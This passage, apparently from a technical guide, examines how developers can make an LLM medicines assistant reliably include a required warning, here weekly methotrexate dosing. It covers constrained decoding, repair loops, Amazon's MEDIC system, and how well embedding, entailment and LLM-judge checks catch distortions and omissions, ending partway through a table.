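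Masking can also force a model to invent something. Suppose the grammar requires one of the seven days, but the assistant has no access to the prescription. Without the mask, the model would most likely write "the day your doctor chose". It gives Monday a probability of 1.2% and each other day 0.3%, for a total of 3%. Masking leaves only the days, so Monday's probability rises to 1.2 ÷ 3, or 40%. The patient is then given a specific day that nobody prescribed. To prevent this, the grammar needs an "unknown" option that sends the request to a person or to another text.

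### How well constrained decoding works

Geng and colleagues tested six constrained decoding systems, including OpenAI's and Google's, on nearly 10,000 JSON *schemas* from real software. JSON is a common text format for records, and a schema defines which named fields a record must have and which values each may hold.

The best system supported twice as many schemas as the worst. Geng and colleagues distinguish between the schemas a system accepts without an error and the schemas its test outputs complied with. The commercial systems supported relatively few schemas, but their outputs nearly always complied with the ones they accepted. Outlines, an open-source system, had a lower compliance rate, mainly because it timed out on some schemas. Accepting a schema doesn't guarantee compliant output, so a developer should still run an ordinary schema validator on the finished output.

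Constraints don't necessarily slow the model down. On one set of schemas, a small model took a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints, 30.3 with Outlines and 6.4 with Guidance, another open-source system. Guidance is faster because it can add text without running the model when the grammar allows only one continuation, as it does for every word of a fixed warning. The benchmark's code is in the Guidance project's own repository, so there is reason for some caution about the ranking.

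Researchers disagree about whether constraints improve or worsen the content. Geng and colleagues report that constrained decoding improved accuracy by up to 4% on the tasks they tested. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites one 2024 study which found that naive grammar constraints push models towards valid but worse text, and another which found that strict formats weaken reasoning. The effect probably depends on the task, the model and how close the required format is to what the model would have written without it. For a medicines assistant, it is safest to compare answers with and without the constraint before launch.

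### A schema with mandatory fields

The program can ask the model to fill in a record instead of writing prose. For methotrexate, the schema might require a *frequency* field, which must be "weekly", "daily" or "unknown", and two text fields, *warning* and *other advice*. Constrained decoding or a validator then ensures that all three fields are present.

The model that wrote Output B would have to include the warning field, but a schema that only requires text accepts an empty string. A minimum length of 20 characters rejects the empty string and "See above", but accepts "Please follow your doctor's advice.", which doesn't mention weekly dosing. For a similar reason, *The Structured Output Benchmark* scores the accuracy of values separately from compliance with the schema.

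The frequency field is easier to check because it has only three permitted values. For Output C, the model would presumably enter "daily", which a program can compare with the prescription. The program should then use this field to generate the sentence that the patient reads, because a sentence the model wrote separately could contradict a correct field. The other advice remains free text, so it still needs a check for contradictions.

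### Regeneration with the checker's complaint

When a draft fails, the program can send it back to the model with the reason. For Output B, it might add this to the prompt: "The draft does not tell the patient to take methotrexate once a week and not every day. Write a corrected answer." This message gives the model more information than a request to try again, including the correct schedule, which the model may not know.

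The new draft might read, "Take methotrexate once a week, never every day. You will need regular blood tests." This fixes the omission but drops Output B's advice to report a new fever or easy bruising. The model rewrote the entire answer, so any sentence could have changed.

Repairing outputs after generation has produced modest measured gains. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) revised outputs this way and raised the share of instructions followed by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions and up to 4 points with ten. Vasileva tested letting models correct their own answers and, separately, giving them up to five attempts. With either method, models handled only one or two more constraints before their success rate collapsed. Asking them to plan first made no difference.

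These results come from benchmarks with several competing instructions. They probably understate how often a model succeeds when only one sentence is missing and the complaint contains that sentence, because copying a given sentence is among the things models do most reliably. But they do suggest that models can struggle when an answer must meet many requirements at once.

### Targeted editing by a second model

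Targeted editing limits the damage by changing only the faulty part:

1. The program numbers the sentences in the draft.
2. The checker identifies the fault and, if it can, the sentence that contains it.
3. A second model proposes an edit, such as "replace sentence 1" or "insert after sentence 2", together with the new text.
4. The program applies the edit and copies every other sentence unchanged.

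The program, rather than the second model, should assemble the final text. If the second model returns the whole answer, it may also change sentences that had nothing wrong with them, and the program would have to compare the two versions to find out.

An edit can change too little or too much. In Output C, the editor replaces "once a day" with "once a week" but leaves "each day" later in the sentence: "Take your methotrexate once a week, at the same time each day, and take folic acid as your doctor has told you." Replacing "daily" with "weekly" everywhere would change too much, because it would also alter the correct folic acid advice in Output A.

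Even a sentence that the editor never touches can change its meaning. Suppose a draft contains these two sentences:

*Your doctor has also prescribed folic acid. Take it with breakfast every day.*

The editor inserts the missing statement between them:

*Your doctor has also prescribed folic acid. Take methotrexate once a week. Take it with breakfast every day.*

Both original sentences are intact, but "it" now refers to methotrexate. A checker that examined only the inserted sentence would find nothing wrong.

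### Check the whole text again, and know when to stop

After every repair, the checker has to examine the complete text against all the requirements, including those that the previous draft met. This also applies to inserted text and filled templates, because they sit next to sentences that the model wrote. The version that the patient receives has to contain both the weekly statement and the advice on fever, so a draft shouldn't pass because each appeared in a different version.

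A reasonable procedure tries the most predictable repair first. If the only fault is a missing fixed statement, the program inserts it. If a statement is wrong, or clashes with the inserted one, the program prompts the model for an edit or a new draft. It then reruns every check. After two failed repairs, or when the time limit runs out, it sends the fallback.

The limit on attempts shortens the user's wait and also matters for safety, because an imperfect checker might accept a faulty text each time it checks a new draft. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually accept some bad answers.

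More attempts are also pointless if no text can pass. Suppose an assistant must include three approved warnings and stay under 50 words, but the warnings total 60 words. Every attempt will fail, either because it shortens a warning or because it exceeds the limit. Such conflicts can be common when requirements accumulate. When Vasileva drew constraints at random, her program rejected about 32% of the combinations of four as impossible to satisfy together, and about 98% of the combinations of twelve. A company's requirements are not random, but it should still check before launch that at least one text can meet each set of requirements that may apply.

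The fallback, such as the pharmacist's approved text on weekly dosing, should not depend on the component that just failed. Developers can run the checker on this text before launch to confirm that it passes. The system should also log failed drafts, because repeated failures on similar questions suggest a bad rule, a missing fact or a fault in the checker.

### MEDIC: medication directions at Amazon Pharmacy

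Amazon Pharmacy has combined several of these methods in MEDIC, a system for the directions on a prescription. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024), written by a team mostly at Amazon, describes the system's design and effects.

When a prescription arrives, a technician types its directions in a standard form that patients can understand. A pharmacist then verifies them. If the pharmacist finds an error and sends the prescription back, the pharmacy records a *near-miss*, an error that somebody caught before it reached the patient. MEDIC suggests directions to the technician in three stages:

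1. Hundreds of rules expand abbreviations and clean up the prescriber's text.
2. A small language model labels the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. The team trained it on 1,000 directions labelled by people and 10,000 synthetic ones.
3. A program fills in some missing parts from a catalogue of medicines and puts all the parts in a fixed order.

For example, "3 tabs weekly" could become "Take 3 tablets by mouth once weekly", where the verb and route come from the catalogue. The language model extracts information but doesn't write the sentence, so it can't add advice.

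Five guardrails stop MEDIC from making a suggestion:

- A part that the model extracted conflicts with the catalogue.
- The model found more than one value for the same part.
- There is a dose but no verb.
- There is no frequency.
- The medicine is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

The guardrails stopped about 20% of cases, and the technician then had to work without a suggestion. This fallback works because a trained person is already there.

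The team compared MEDIC with a language model that they had trained on 1.5 million pairs of raw and verified directions to write the whole direction. On 1,200 prescriptions, that model made 1.51 times as many errors that could have led to near-misses as MEDIC. But on the roughly 80% of cases where MEDIC made a suggestion, the other model made only 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. MEDIC's overall advantage therefore came from stopping in difficult cases, where the other model wrote wrong directions with high confidence. The comparison somewhat overstates this advantage because it leaves out any mistakes that technicians would make when typing those cases by hand.

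In live use, near-misses related to directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) compared with the pharmacy's previous software. This was a before-and-after study, so other changes in the pharmacy could have contributed. Near-misses include only the errors that pharmacists caught, so the fall suggests fewer errors only if pharmacists were as watchful as before. The study didn't measure errors that reached patients.

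Pais and colleagues use methotrexate as an example of a dangerous mistake, in which a technician types "once daily" where the prescriber wrote "once weekly". MEDIC has a second function for such cases, which extracts the parts of the prescriber's and technician's directions, compares them and flags any difference. In a test on past near-misses, it flagged 95.1% of the errors. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that performance in live use differed from this figure, and they attribute the difference to unpredictable human behaviour, system limitations and poor data.

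If the prescriber wrote "once daily" by mistake and the technician copied it, the two directions match and the comparison misses the error. The catalogue could expose the error if it listed methotrexate as a weekly medicine, but that entry would also block correct directions for the cancer patients who take it more often.

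## Can a semantic check tell that a claim has been distorted?

Unless a system sends only fixed text, part of each answer is in the model's own words, and a semantic check has to compare the meaning of that part with the required statement. Programs can do this in several ways, but some of them rate "once a day" as nearly the same as "once a week".

The examples below use a version of the requirement that includes its condition: *People with rheumatoid arthritis should take methotrexate once a week.*

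### Word overlap and embeddings

The simplest checks count shared words. The Jaccard index, a common score, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in both texts combined. Suppose the requirement is "People with rheumatoid arthritis should take methotrexate once a week." Changing "week" to "day" makes the claim wrong, but the two sentences still share nine of eleven distinct words, so the score is 0.82. "For RA, MTX is one dose every seven days" is a correct paraphrase, but it shares no words with the requirement and scores 0. A checker that passes every text scoring above a threshold therefore can't accept the paraphrase and reject the daily dose.

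Embeddings handle paraphrase better. An *embedding* is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model computes from a text so that texts about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors *u* and *v* is *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 when they point the same way. As before, the checker passes a text whose score exceeds a threshold. An embedding can place "MTX" close to "methotrexate". But *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that this kind of similarity depends mainly on topic and ignores negation. Changing "week" to "day" also leaves the topic the same, so the distorted text may still pass.

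*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) traces the weakness to representing a sentence as a single vector. The vector's direction has to capture everything the sentence means, including who does what to whom and what "not" applies to. In a long sentence, one word can have a tiny effect on that direction. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence about grant funding and the same sentence with "not" added had a similarity of 0.98.

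Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed semantic check meant to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed in meaning. The check flagged rewrites whose cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60, and it missed all 56 that changed the meaning. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" scored 0.96. A different threshold would have helped very little, because the faulty rewrites scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, while 15 correct ones scored between 0.869 and 0.993. The check did worst on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should", which are the changes that matter most in a dosing instruction.

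The failure occurs because a writer can reverse an instruction by changing one word, while restating it in fresh words changes most of them. In Frias's texts, word overlap with the original (Jaccard score) was about 0.72 for reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements. When reversals and paraphrases had the same word overlap, the best embedding models separated them fairly well, so the vectors do contain some information about meaning. But the best threshold changed with the amount of overlap, so no single threshold worked well. The study is small and one person labelled its texts, though its result agrees with the arithmetic for "day" and "week".

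### Entailment classifiers

An *entailment classifier* is a model trained to compare two texts in a fixed order, a *premise* and then a *hypothesis*. It returns the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (*neutral*). The decision rule can use two thresholds, for instance accepting a pair when the probability of entailment is at least 0.9 and that of contradiction is at most 0.05. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) sets a threshold for entailment and another for contradiction to check that reworded medical exam questions have kept their meaning.

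Suppose an entailment classifier is given the weekly methotrexate requirement as its hypothesis. If the premise is "People with rheumatoid arthritis should take methotrexate once a day", the classifier should assign most of the probability to contradiction. If the premise only recommends blood tests, it should assign most of the probability to neutral. The classifier can therefore distinguish a distortion from an omission, at least in principle, whereas a similarity score has no separate categories for the two.

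Accuracy on one set of texts may not carry over to another. Frias replaced the similarity check with an entailment model and measured the *area under the curve* (AUC) of detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty text gets a worse score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The entailment model reached 0.831 on one set of rewrites but only 0.533 on a second set, written separately. The second set had just 40 texts, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model may have been somewhat better than guessing.

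### Which text is the premise?

The classifier can test whether the source supports the output, with the source as the premise and the output as the hypothesis. It can also test whether the output conveys a required statement, with the output as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis. An output can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

"People with rheumatoid arthritis should not take methotrexate every day" follows from the weekly requirement, so it passes the support test. But it doesn't convey the requirement, because it also allows taking the tablets every other day. "People with rheumatoid arthritis should take methotrexate once a week, on Monday" conveys the requirement, but the requirement doesn't support the part about Monday. To check the day, the program needs the patient's prescription as the premise.

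*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* tests entailment in both directions, because a reworded exam question should mean neither more nor less than the original. That test would be too strict for a required statement, since it would reject the correct sentence about Monday. A medicines assistant should instead check whether the answer conveys the required statement and, separately, whether the label and the prescription support the rest of the answer.

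Entailment holds between statements that can be true or false, but "Take methotrexate once a week" is an instruction. The hypothesis is clearer when written as "The answer tells the patient to take methotrexate once a week", or as a statement of what patients should do.

### Claim splitting, question answering and LLM judges

A long answer may contain one wrong detail among many correct ones. *Claim splitting* breaks the answer into statements that can each be true or false, then checks each one with an entailment classifier or a judge. Output C, the daily-dosing answer, splits into three claims: take methotrexate once a day, take it at the same time each day, and take folic acid as your doctor has told you. Evaluators often report the share of claims that pass, but a single contradicted claim should be enough to block the answer from release.

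*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) presents a checker that splits claims and asks several models closed questions about the parts. On a set of news summaries, it correctly judged 15 that one of its models got wrong when reading each summary as a whole. Eight of those 15 gains came from checking one sentence at a time. But splitting can remove context. On its own, "Take it every day" could refer to methotrexate or folic acid, so the program that splits the text has to replace "it" and may choose the wrong medicine.

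*Question answering* compares two texts by answering the same questions from each. For example, the answer to "How often should people with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate?" is "once a week" in the requirement but "once a day" in a faulty output. The score is the share of questions with matching answers. For a required statement, the program should flag every mismatch and every question that the output doesn't answer.

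The method can detect a distortion only if its questions cover the detail that changed. A question about frequency, for example, doesn't test which patients the statement applies to. Direction matters here too. Questions written from the requirement and answered from the output test whether the output conveys the requirement, while questions written from the output and answered from the source test whether the source supports the output.

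Hobbs and Hinson list two 2022 metrics among the earlier checkers: QAFactEval, which uses question answering, and SummaC, which uses entailment. The current leaders are language models and "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

An LLM judge can return a label or a score. The prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) offers three labels for each claim: the reference supports it, contradicts it or doesn't address it. It instructs the judge to use only the reference, not its own medical knowledge. It treats certainty as part of the claim, so a claim counts as contradicted if it asserts what the reference only suggests or hedges what the reference states outright. If the judge returns a score, the developer has to choose a threshold. Some judges in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, for instance, scored notes from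 0 to 10 and flagged any that scored 7 or below.

Judges can apply detailed instructions like these to a whole answer, but they can be inconsistent. The judges in that study gave the same verdict on the same note in 93.2% of repeated runs. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports opposite verdicts on identical prompts about metformin, a diabetes medicine, for a patient with severe kidney disease.

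### Five distortions of the weekly statement

The table shows the results of these checks on five distortions and one correct paraphrase. In the support column, the requirement is the source. The word-overlap scores are Jaccard scores against the requirement.

| Output | Word overlap | Does the requirement support it? | Does it convey the requirement? | Checks that should catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
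| **Daily for weekly:** People with rheumatoid arthritis should take methotrexate once a day. | 0.82 | No, contradiction | No, contradiction | Entailment in either direction, a question about frequency, a judge |
| **"Usually":** People with rheumatoid arthritis should usually take methotrexate once a week. | 0.91 | Arguably yes | No | Entailment from output to requirement, a judge told to compare certainty |
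| **Dropped condition:** People should take methotrexate once a week. | 0.70 | No, neutral | Yes | Entailment from source to output, a question about who it applies to, a judge told to compare conditions |
| **Changed subject:** People with rheumatoid arthritis should take folic acid once a week. | 0.75 | No, neutral | No, neutral | Entailment in either direction, a question about methotrexate, a judge |
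| **Cancelled:** People with rheumatoid arthritis should take methotrexate once a week. After a missed dose, one tablet each morning is fine. | 0.53 | No | The first sentence does, the whole text doesn't | A judge reading the whole text, or a search of every claim for contradictions |
| **Correct paraphrase:** For RA, MTX is one dose every seven days. | 0.00 | Yes | Yes | None |

All five distortions have higher word-overlap scores than the correct paraphrase, so any overlap threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts all five distortions. The paraphrase would probably score much higher on embedding similarity, but Frias's results suggest that most of the distortions would score just as high.

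"Usually" weakens the requirement. Taken literally, anything people should always do is also something they should usually do, so a support check may pass the sentence. But to a patient, "usually" suggests exceptions. Testing whether the output conveys the requirement catches the change.

Dropping the condition has the opposite effect. The sentence "Everybody should take methotrexate once a week" implies that people with rheumatoid arthritis should, so it conveys the requirement. But it is false for some cancer patients, and only the support test detects that. A system that checks only whether the output conveys each required statement will therefore accept overgeneralised versions.

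In standard logic, a text that contradicts itself entails every statement, because it can never be true and so can't be true while the other statement is false. By that definition, the fifth output conveys the weekly requirement even though it cancels that requirement, so the rule has to ban contradictions separately. The program also has to work out that "one tablet" means methotrexate.

An answer can undermine a required claim without contradicting it. "Older leaflets say that people with rheumatoid arthritis should take methotrexate once a week" contains the whole requirement but implies that the advice is out of date. "Many people find a daily routine easier", placed after the correct sentence, is true of routines in general but could suggest taking methotrexate daily. An entailment classifier may well return "neutral" for both. A judge model that sees the whole answer is more likely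 to catch them, especially if its prompt describes such cases.

### Accuracy on current benchmarks

Language models still distort their sources. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four large developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a supplied text.

Many developers use LLM-AggreFact to measure how well checkers catch such errors. It combines eleven sets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its leaderboard ranks checkers by *balanced accuracy*, the mean of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing scores 50%. In mid-November 2026, the six best published averages ranged from 77.8% to 79.5%, and Hobbs and Hinson's checker scored 79.5%. *HalluGuard* had already reported 77.4% for a small model called MiniCheck-7B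 in 2025, so the top score had risen by only about two points.

Checkers with similar averages can make quite different errors. Hobbs and Hinson compared their combination of three models with each model alone on 2,992 of the claims.

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First decision model | 67.8% | 10.5% |
| Second decision model | 66.6% | 11.0% |
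| Frontier language model | 79.5% | 20.3% |
| All three combined | 77.5% | 17.5% |

These rates apply to single claims, and false alarms add up over a long answer. If the first decision model checked ten correct claims and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one about 67% of the time (1 − 0.895¹⁰). Checking one required statement is therefore much more practical than checking every claim.

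The combined checker flags a contradiction only when two models agree on it. Hobbs and Hinson chose this because false alarms waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker. A medicines assistant may need to accept more false alarms to avoid misses, since a false alarm about weekly dosing leads to one unnecessary repair, while a miss can send a patient the wrong schedule.

The part of the benchmark closest to the methotrexate case consists of news summaries that are mostly right but may contain one wrong detail. The combined checker caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries (58%), and the first decision model caught 21 (37%).

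Numbers seem to need an exact comparison, because similar sentences can state different quantities. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) adds a separate check of values and units for this reason. Such a check has to recognize that "three 2.5 mg tablets" and "7.5 mg" are the same dose. Hobbs and Hinson tested a rule that compared numbers in the claim with those in the source. It caught 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones, about 0.5% of each group, so there is little sign that it helped overall.

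Hobbs and Hinson own the company that sells this checker, and they can't rule out that its models' training data included the benchmark's public labels. But they froze the checker before the test and published its output for every claim.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on the choice of texts. In *DocScope* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge agreed with human labels on the factual consistency of answers about long documents 90.8% of the time, and the paper calls this yes-or-no task largely saturated for the strongest judges. On FaithBench, whose articles were chosen because detectors often disagreed about their summaries, judges from 2025 or earlier had a balanced accuracy of 60.8% to 84.0% in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). In *HalluPeer* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 caught 85.0% of the hallucinations in real peer reviews and wrongly flagged only 0.3% of correct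 items. There were just 20 hallucinations, so one more miss would have lowered the detection rate by five percentage points.

Faulty labels also lower the scores. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) examined 1,749 examples from fact-checking benchmarks and found 117 with wrong labels and 159 that were ambiguous, about 16% in total. Some verdicts counted as mistakes on such benchmarks are therefore correct or open to reasonable disagreement. None of these figures gives the detection rate for a weekly dosing statement, which a developer has to measure on the assistant's own answers.

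### MEDEC: planted medical errors

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,848 clinical texts, each of which is either correct or contains one error. Annotators with medical backgrounds created 3,360 of them by turning exam questions into short case descriptions and inserting either the right answer or a wrong one. The other 488 are real notes from three US hospital systems, and medical students put errors into half of them. Each error concerns the diagnosis, the next step in care, the treatment, the choice of medicine or the organism that caused an infection.

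In one example, a woman has had painful, stiff hands since shortly after a minor respiratory infection. The last sentence reads "Methotrexate is given", but the correct medicine is prednisone. No source document would reveal the error, so a checker needs medical knowledge to find it.

In the original results, which are now out of date, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly classified 70.2% of the texts as faulty or error-free. Two doctors who judged a subset of the texts scored 79.6% and 71.6%.

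*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* later tested an LLM judge on 300 MEDEC texts, 156 with an error and 144 without. The judge scored each text eight times, and the study combined the scores. The AUC was 0.811, meaning a randomly chosen faulty text got a worse score than a randomly chosen correct one about 81% of the time. At a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of the correct texts, the judge caught 80 of the 156 errors (51.3%).

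The threshold and the prompt can make this result look much better or worse. At its usual threshold, a judge that checked only for faithfulness flagged 87.8% of the faulty texts, but also 52.8% of the correct ones. Adding an instruction to check for completeness raised these figures to 96.8% and 72.9%. The judge separated faulty texts from correct ones about equally well with either prompt. The AUC was 0.800 for one and 0.811 for the other, and the detection rate at 10% false alarms was the same.

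The judge had no reasoning budget and had to keep its answers short, so one with more room to reason might do better. Checking an answer against a written statement about weekly dosing should also be easier than finding a wrong diagnosis without a reference. Still, the result is a reason not to approve an answer just because a judge, asked whether it "contains any medical errors", reports none. The same judge did much worse when the fault was a missing fact.

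### Changes of certainty

Models often change how certain a statement sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray, but the rewrite stated it as the explanation.

To measure such changes, they showed an LLM judge the original and the rewrite without saying which was which, and asked which one expressed the main finding with more certainty. They then swapped the order and asked again, counting the pair as a tie if the two answers favored different texts. Earlier classifiers, which scored each text separately, gave almost everything a high score and did not detect the differences.

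The judge found that models changed the certainty in up to 75% of cases when they rewrote scientific findings as news. The rate was 24% to 38% when they paraphrased sentences from radiology reports and 13% to 27% when they simplified those sentences for patients. The problem persisted in larger models, with Claude Opus 4.7 changing the certainty in 27% of its medical paraphrases. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

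For a required warning, lowered certainty is usually the greater danger, because it weakens "do not take it every day" to "it is generally best not to take it every day". The five models lowered certainty in about 5% to 20% of their medical rewrites. A support check could easily pass these softened versions, since a source that states a claim outright also supports a more cautious version of it.

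Each further rewrite can distort a claim more. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, certainty had risen in 20% of cases after one round and in 40% after five. A system that drafts, simplifies and then repairs an answer should therefore compare the final version with the original source, not with the previous draft.

Instructing the models to preserve certainty helped only partly. With this and two other instructions in the prompt, the share of paraphrases that changed a scientific finding's certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The remaining changes were split about evenly between increases and decreases.

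Judges can also receive more specific instructions. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a question about whether a summary overstates a conclusion by leaving out hedges such as "may" or "suggests". For a single required statement, listing the unacceptable hedges is simpler. A pharmacist can decide once that "usually", "generally" and "often" all fail.

### Changes of scope

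A claim can also become broader than its source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three changes:

- A finding about particular people became a claim about a whole group.
- A result in the past tense moved into the present tense.
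- A description became a recommendation.

One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, at 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom also took other diabetes medicines. The summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary omitted the dose, the duration and the comparison with placebo, and its safety claim was much broader than the original.

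DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in human experts' summaries of the same articles. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. Overall, instructing models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

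All of these models are now old. Not every change Peters and Chin-Yee counted is a mistake, and putting a well-established result in the present tense may be harmless. But omitting the condition is a serious error when a medicine's schedule depends on the disease.

The judge's instructions in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) separate such faults. The judge first decides whether the quoted source makes the same point as the claim at all. If it doesn't, the claim is an unsupported addition. If it does, but the claim goes further, the judge classifies the overstatement. *Strength inflation* means the claim is more certain than the source, as when "may consider" becomes "should". *Scope inflation* means the claim drops a condition or widens a group. The distinction helps with repair, because the program can restore a missing condition but may have to delete an unsupported addition.

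### Buried statements and the reader

An answer can convey the requirement and still fail to warn a patient who stops reading after the first line. Suppose a 900-word answer opens with "Take three tablets", discusses side effects, diet and alcohol, and mentions in its fourteenth paragraph that people with rheumatoid arthritis should take methotrexate once a week. An entailment classifier that compares that sentence with the requirement should pass the answer, and so should a judge asked only whether the answer includes the statement.

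A text can also imply the required claim without stating it. "Take three tablets this Monday. Your next dose is the following Monday, and so on" implies a weekly schedule, but the patient has to work that out. The requirement should therefore specify whether implying the claim is enough.

Some of this is easy to check. A classifier or judge finds the weekly statement, and ordinary code checks its position. The code can require the statement to appear before the first mention of a number of tablets, within the first two sentences, or in its own paragraph.

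Entailment checks compare texts, but whether somebody has been adequately warned depends on how that person understands the text. Readers differ even in how they interpret a single sentence. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts sounded more certain, agreement was weak, about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A judge that matches the average reader can therefore still be wrong about how a particular patient will understand a warning.

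Question answering seems to come closer to testing comprehension, because it extracts an answer from the output as a patient would. But a language model can easily pick one sentence out of fourteen paragraphs, so it will often find information that a worried patient would miss.

Tests with real readers can supply evidence that the checks lack about how people understand an answer. Suppose a pharmacy shows patients two versions of an answer and asks on how many days they would take methotrexate next week. If 97 out of 100 say "one" when the required statement comes first, but only 80 do when it comes in the sixth paragraph, the pharmacy has a reason to require that the statement come first, and the checker can then enforce this.

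This works best when the rest of the answer is also fixed. If a model writes new surrounding text each time, the test results apply only to the extent that the new answer resembles the ones patients read. An added paragraph about daily folic acid could confuse readers who understood the tested version, even if every sentence in the added paragraph is true.

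## Can a semantic check tell that something is missing?

A judge checking for distortions can compare each suspicious sentence with a source. Output B omits weekly dosing but contains no suspicious sentence, so a judge asked "Is anything missing?" has to come up with the weekly dosing statement itself before it can detect the omission.

### AbsenceBench: finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on the simplest kind of omission. Each model receives an original text and a copy with about 10% of the lines deleted, and must identify the missing lines. The texts are poems, lists of numbers and proposed code changes, and the 4,302 tasks average about 5,000 tokens each. An ordinary program can solve them by comparing the two versions line by line.

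The score, F1, combines the share of missing lines a model lists with the share of its listed lines that are missing. A perfect score is 100. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2. No model scored above 40.0 on the code changes.

Three of the models also took a version of the test with lines inserted instead of deleted. They were much better at finding text that didn't belong:

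| | F1 for inserted lines | F1 for deleted lines |
|---|---|---|
| Poems | nearly 99.5 | 30.2 to 73.5 |
| Code changes | at least 86.2 | 29.0 to 35.7 |

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism by which these models weigh earlier tokens when choosing the next one. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no tokens to weigh. To test this, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick.

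This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows where to look, which would help with almost any way of comparing two texts. A checker can't add the marker itself, since it would have to know already where something is missing.

The models did worse when fewer lines were missing. This suggests they may also struggle to check for required statements, where a text may lack only one fact. Part of the effect may come from the F1 score, because a few wrongly listed lines lower it more when few lines are missing.

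These models are now old. The AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still gave results for only the original 14 in June 2026. The scores also depend on how the test is run. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reran the benchmark with two pipelines. On 887 examples that lacked an average of 3.8 lines, one pipeline listed 13.1 lines per example as missing and the other listed 26.1. AbsenceBench is therefore less useful for judging how well any current model finds omissions than for showing that omissions are harder to find than insertions.

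### Making notes that lack exactly one fact

No program can find the omissions in a clinical note by comparing lines, because the note isn't a shortened copy of the consultation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, from a team at Composo, which builds evaluation tools, measured how well LLM judges do on such notes. The judges received the transcript and the note, as they would in use.

The team needed notes that certainly lacked a known fact. Notes written by clinicians couldn't serve as the standard of completeness. An audit of 98 of them, from two public collections of mock consultations, found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note, and an average of 7 to 11. So the team worked from the transcripts instead:

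1. A model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing any note.
2. Three model critics audited the list.
3. The team used the list to repair the clinician's note, which gave a *clean note*.
4. They removed, added or altered one fact to make a flawed twin of the clean note.
5. A panel of models checked the change and rejected the pair if it had failed.

The removals often failed. Of 1,791 facts in the clean notes, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place, so deleting one sentence did not remove the fact. The panel accepted only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely.

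The finished set has 500 pairs, of which 298 have an omission and 202 have an added or altered fact. The main tests used 495 of these pairs, including 293 with omissions, plus 112 clean notes. The consultations used actors, simulated patients or invented scenarios, not real patients.

### Eight judges

The team built eight judges, one for every combination of three two-way choices. Each judge either checked only that the transcript supported the note, or also checked that nothing important was missing. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The team either used a single verdict from the judge or combined eight verdicts.

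*Paired discrimination* measures how often a judge rates the flawed note worse than the clean version of the same note, counting a tie as half. For example, the judge that checked for completeness and gave a single score rated the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%. Its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

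A real checker has only one draft and no clean twin, so the table also shows how many single notes each judge flagged.

| Judge | Paired, added or altered facts | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
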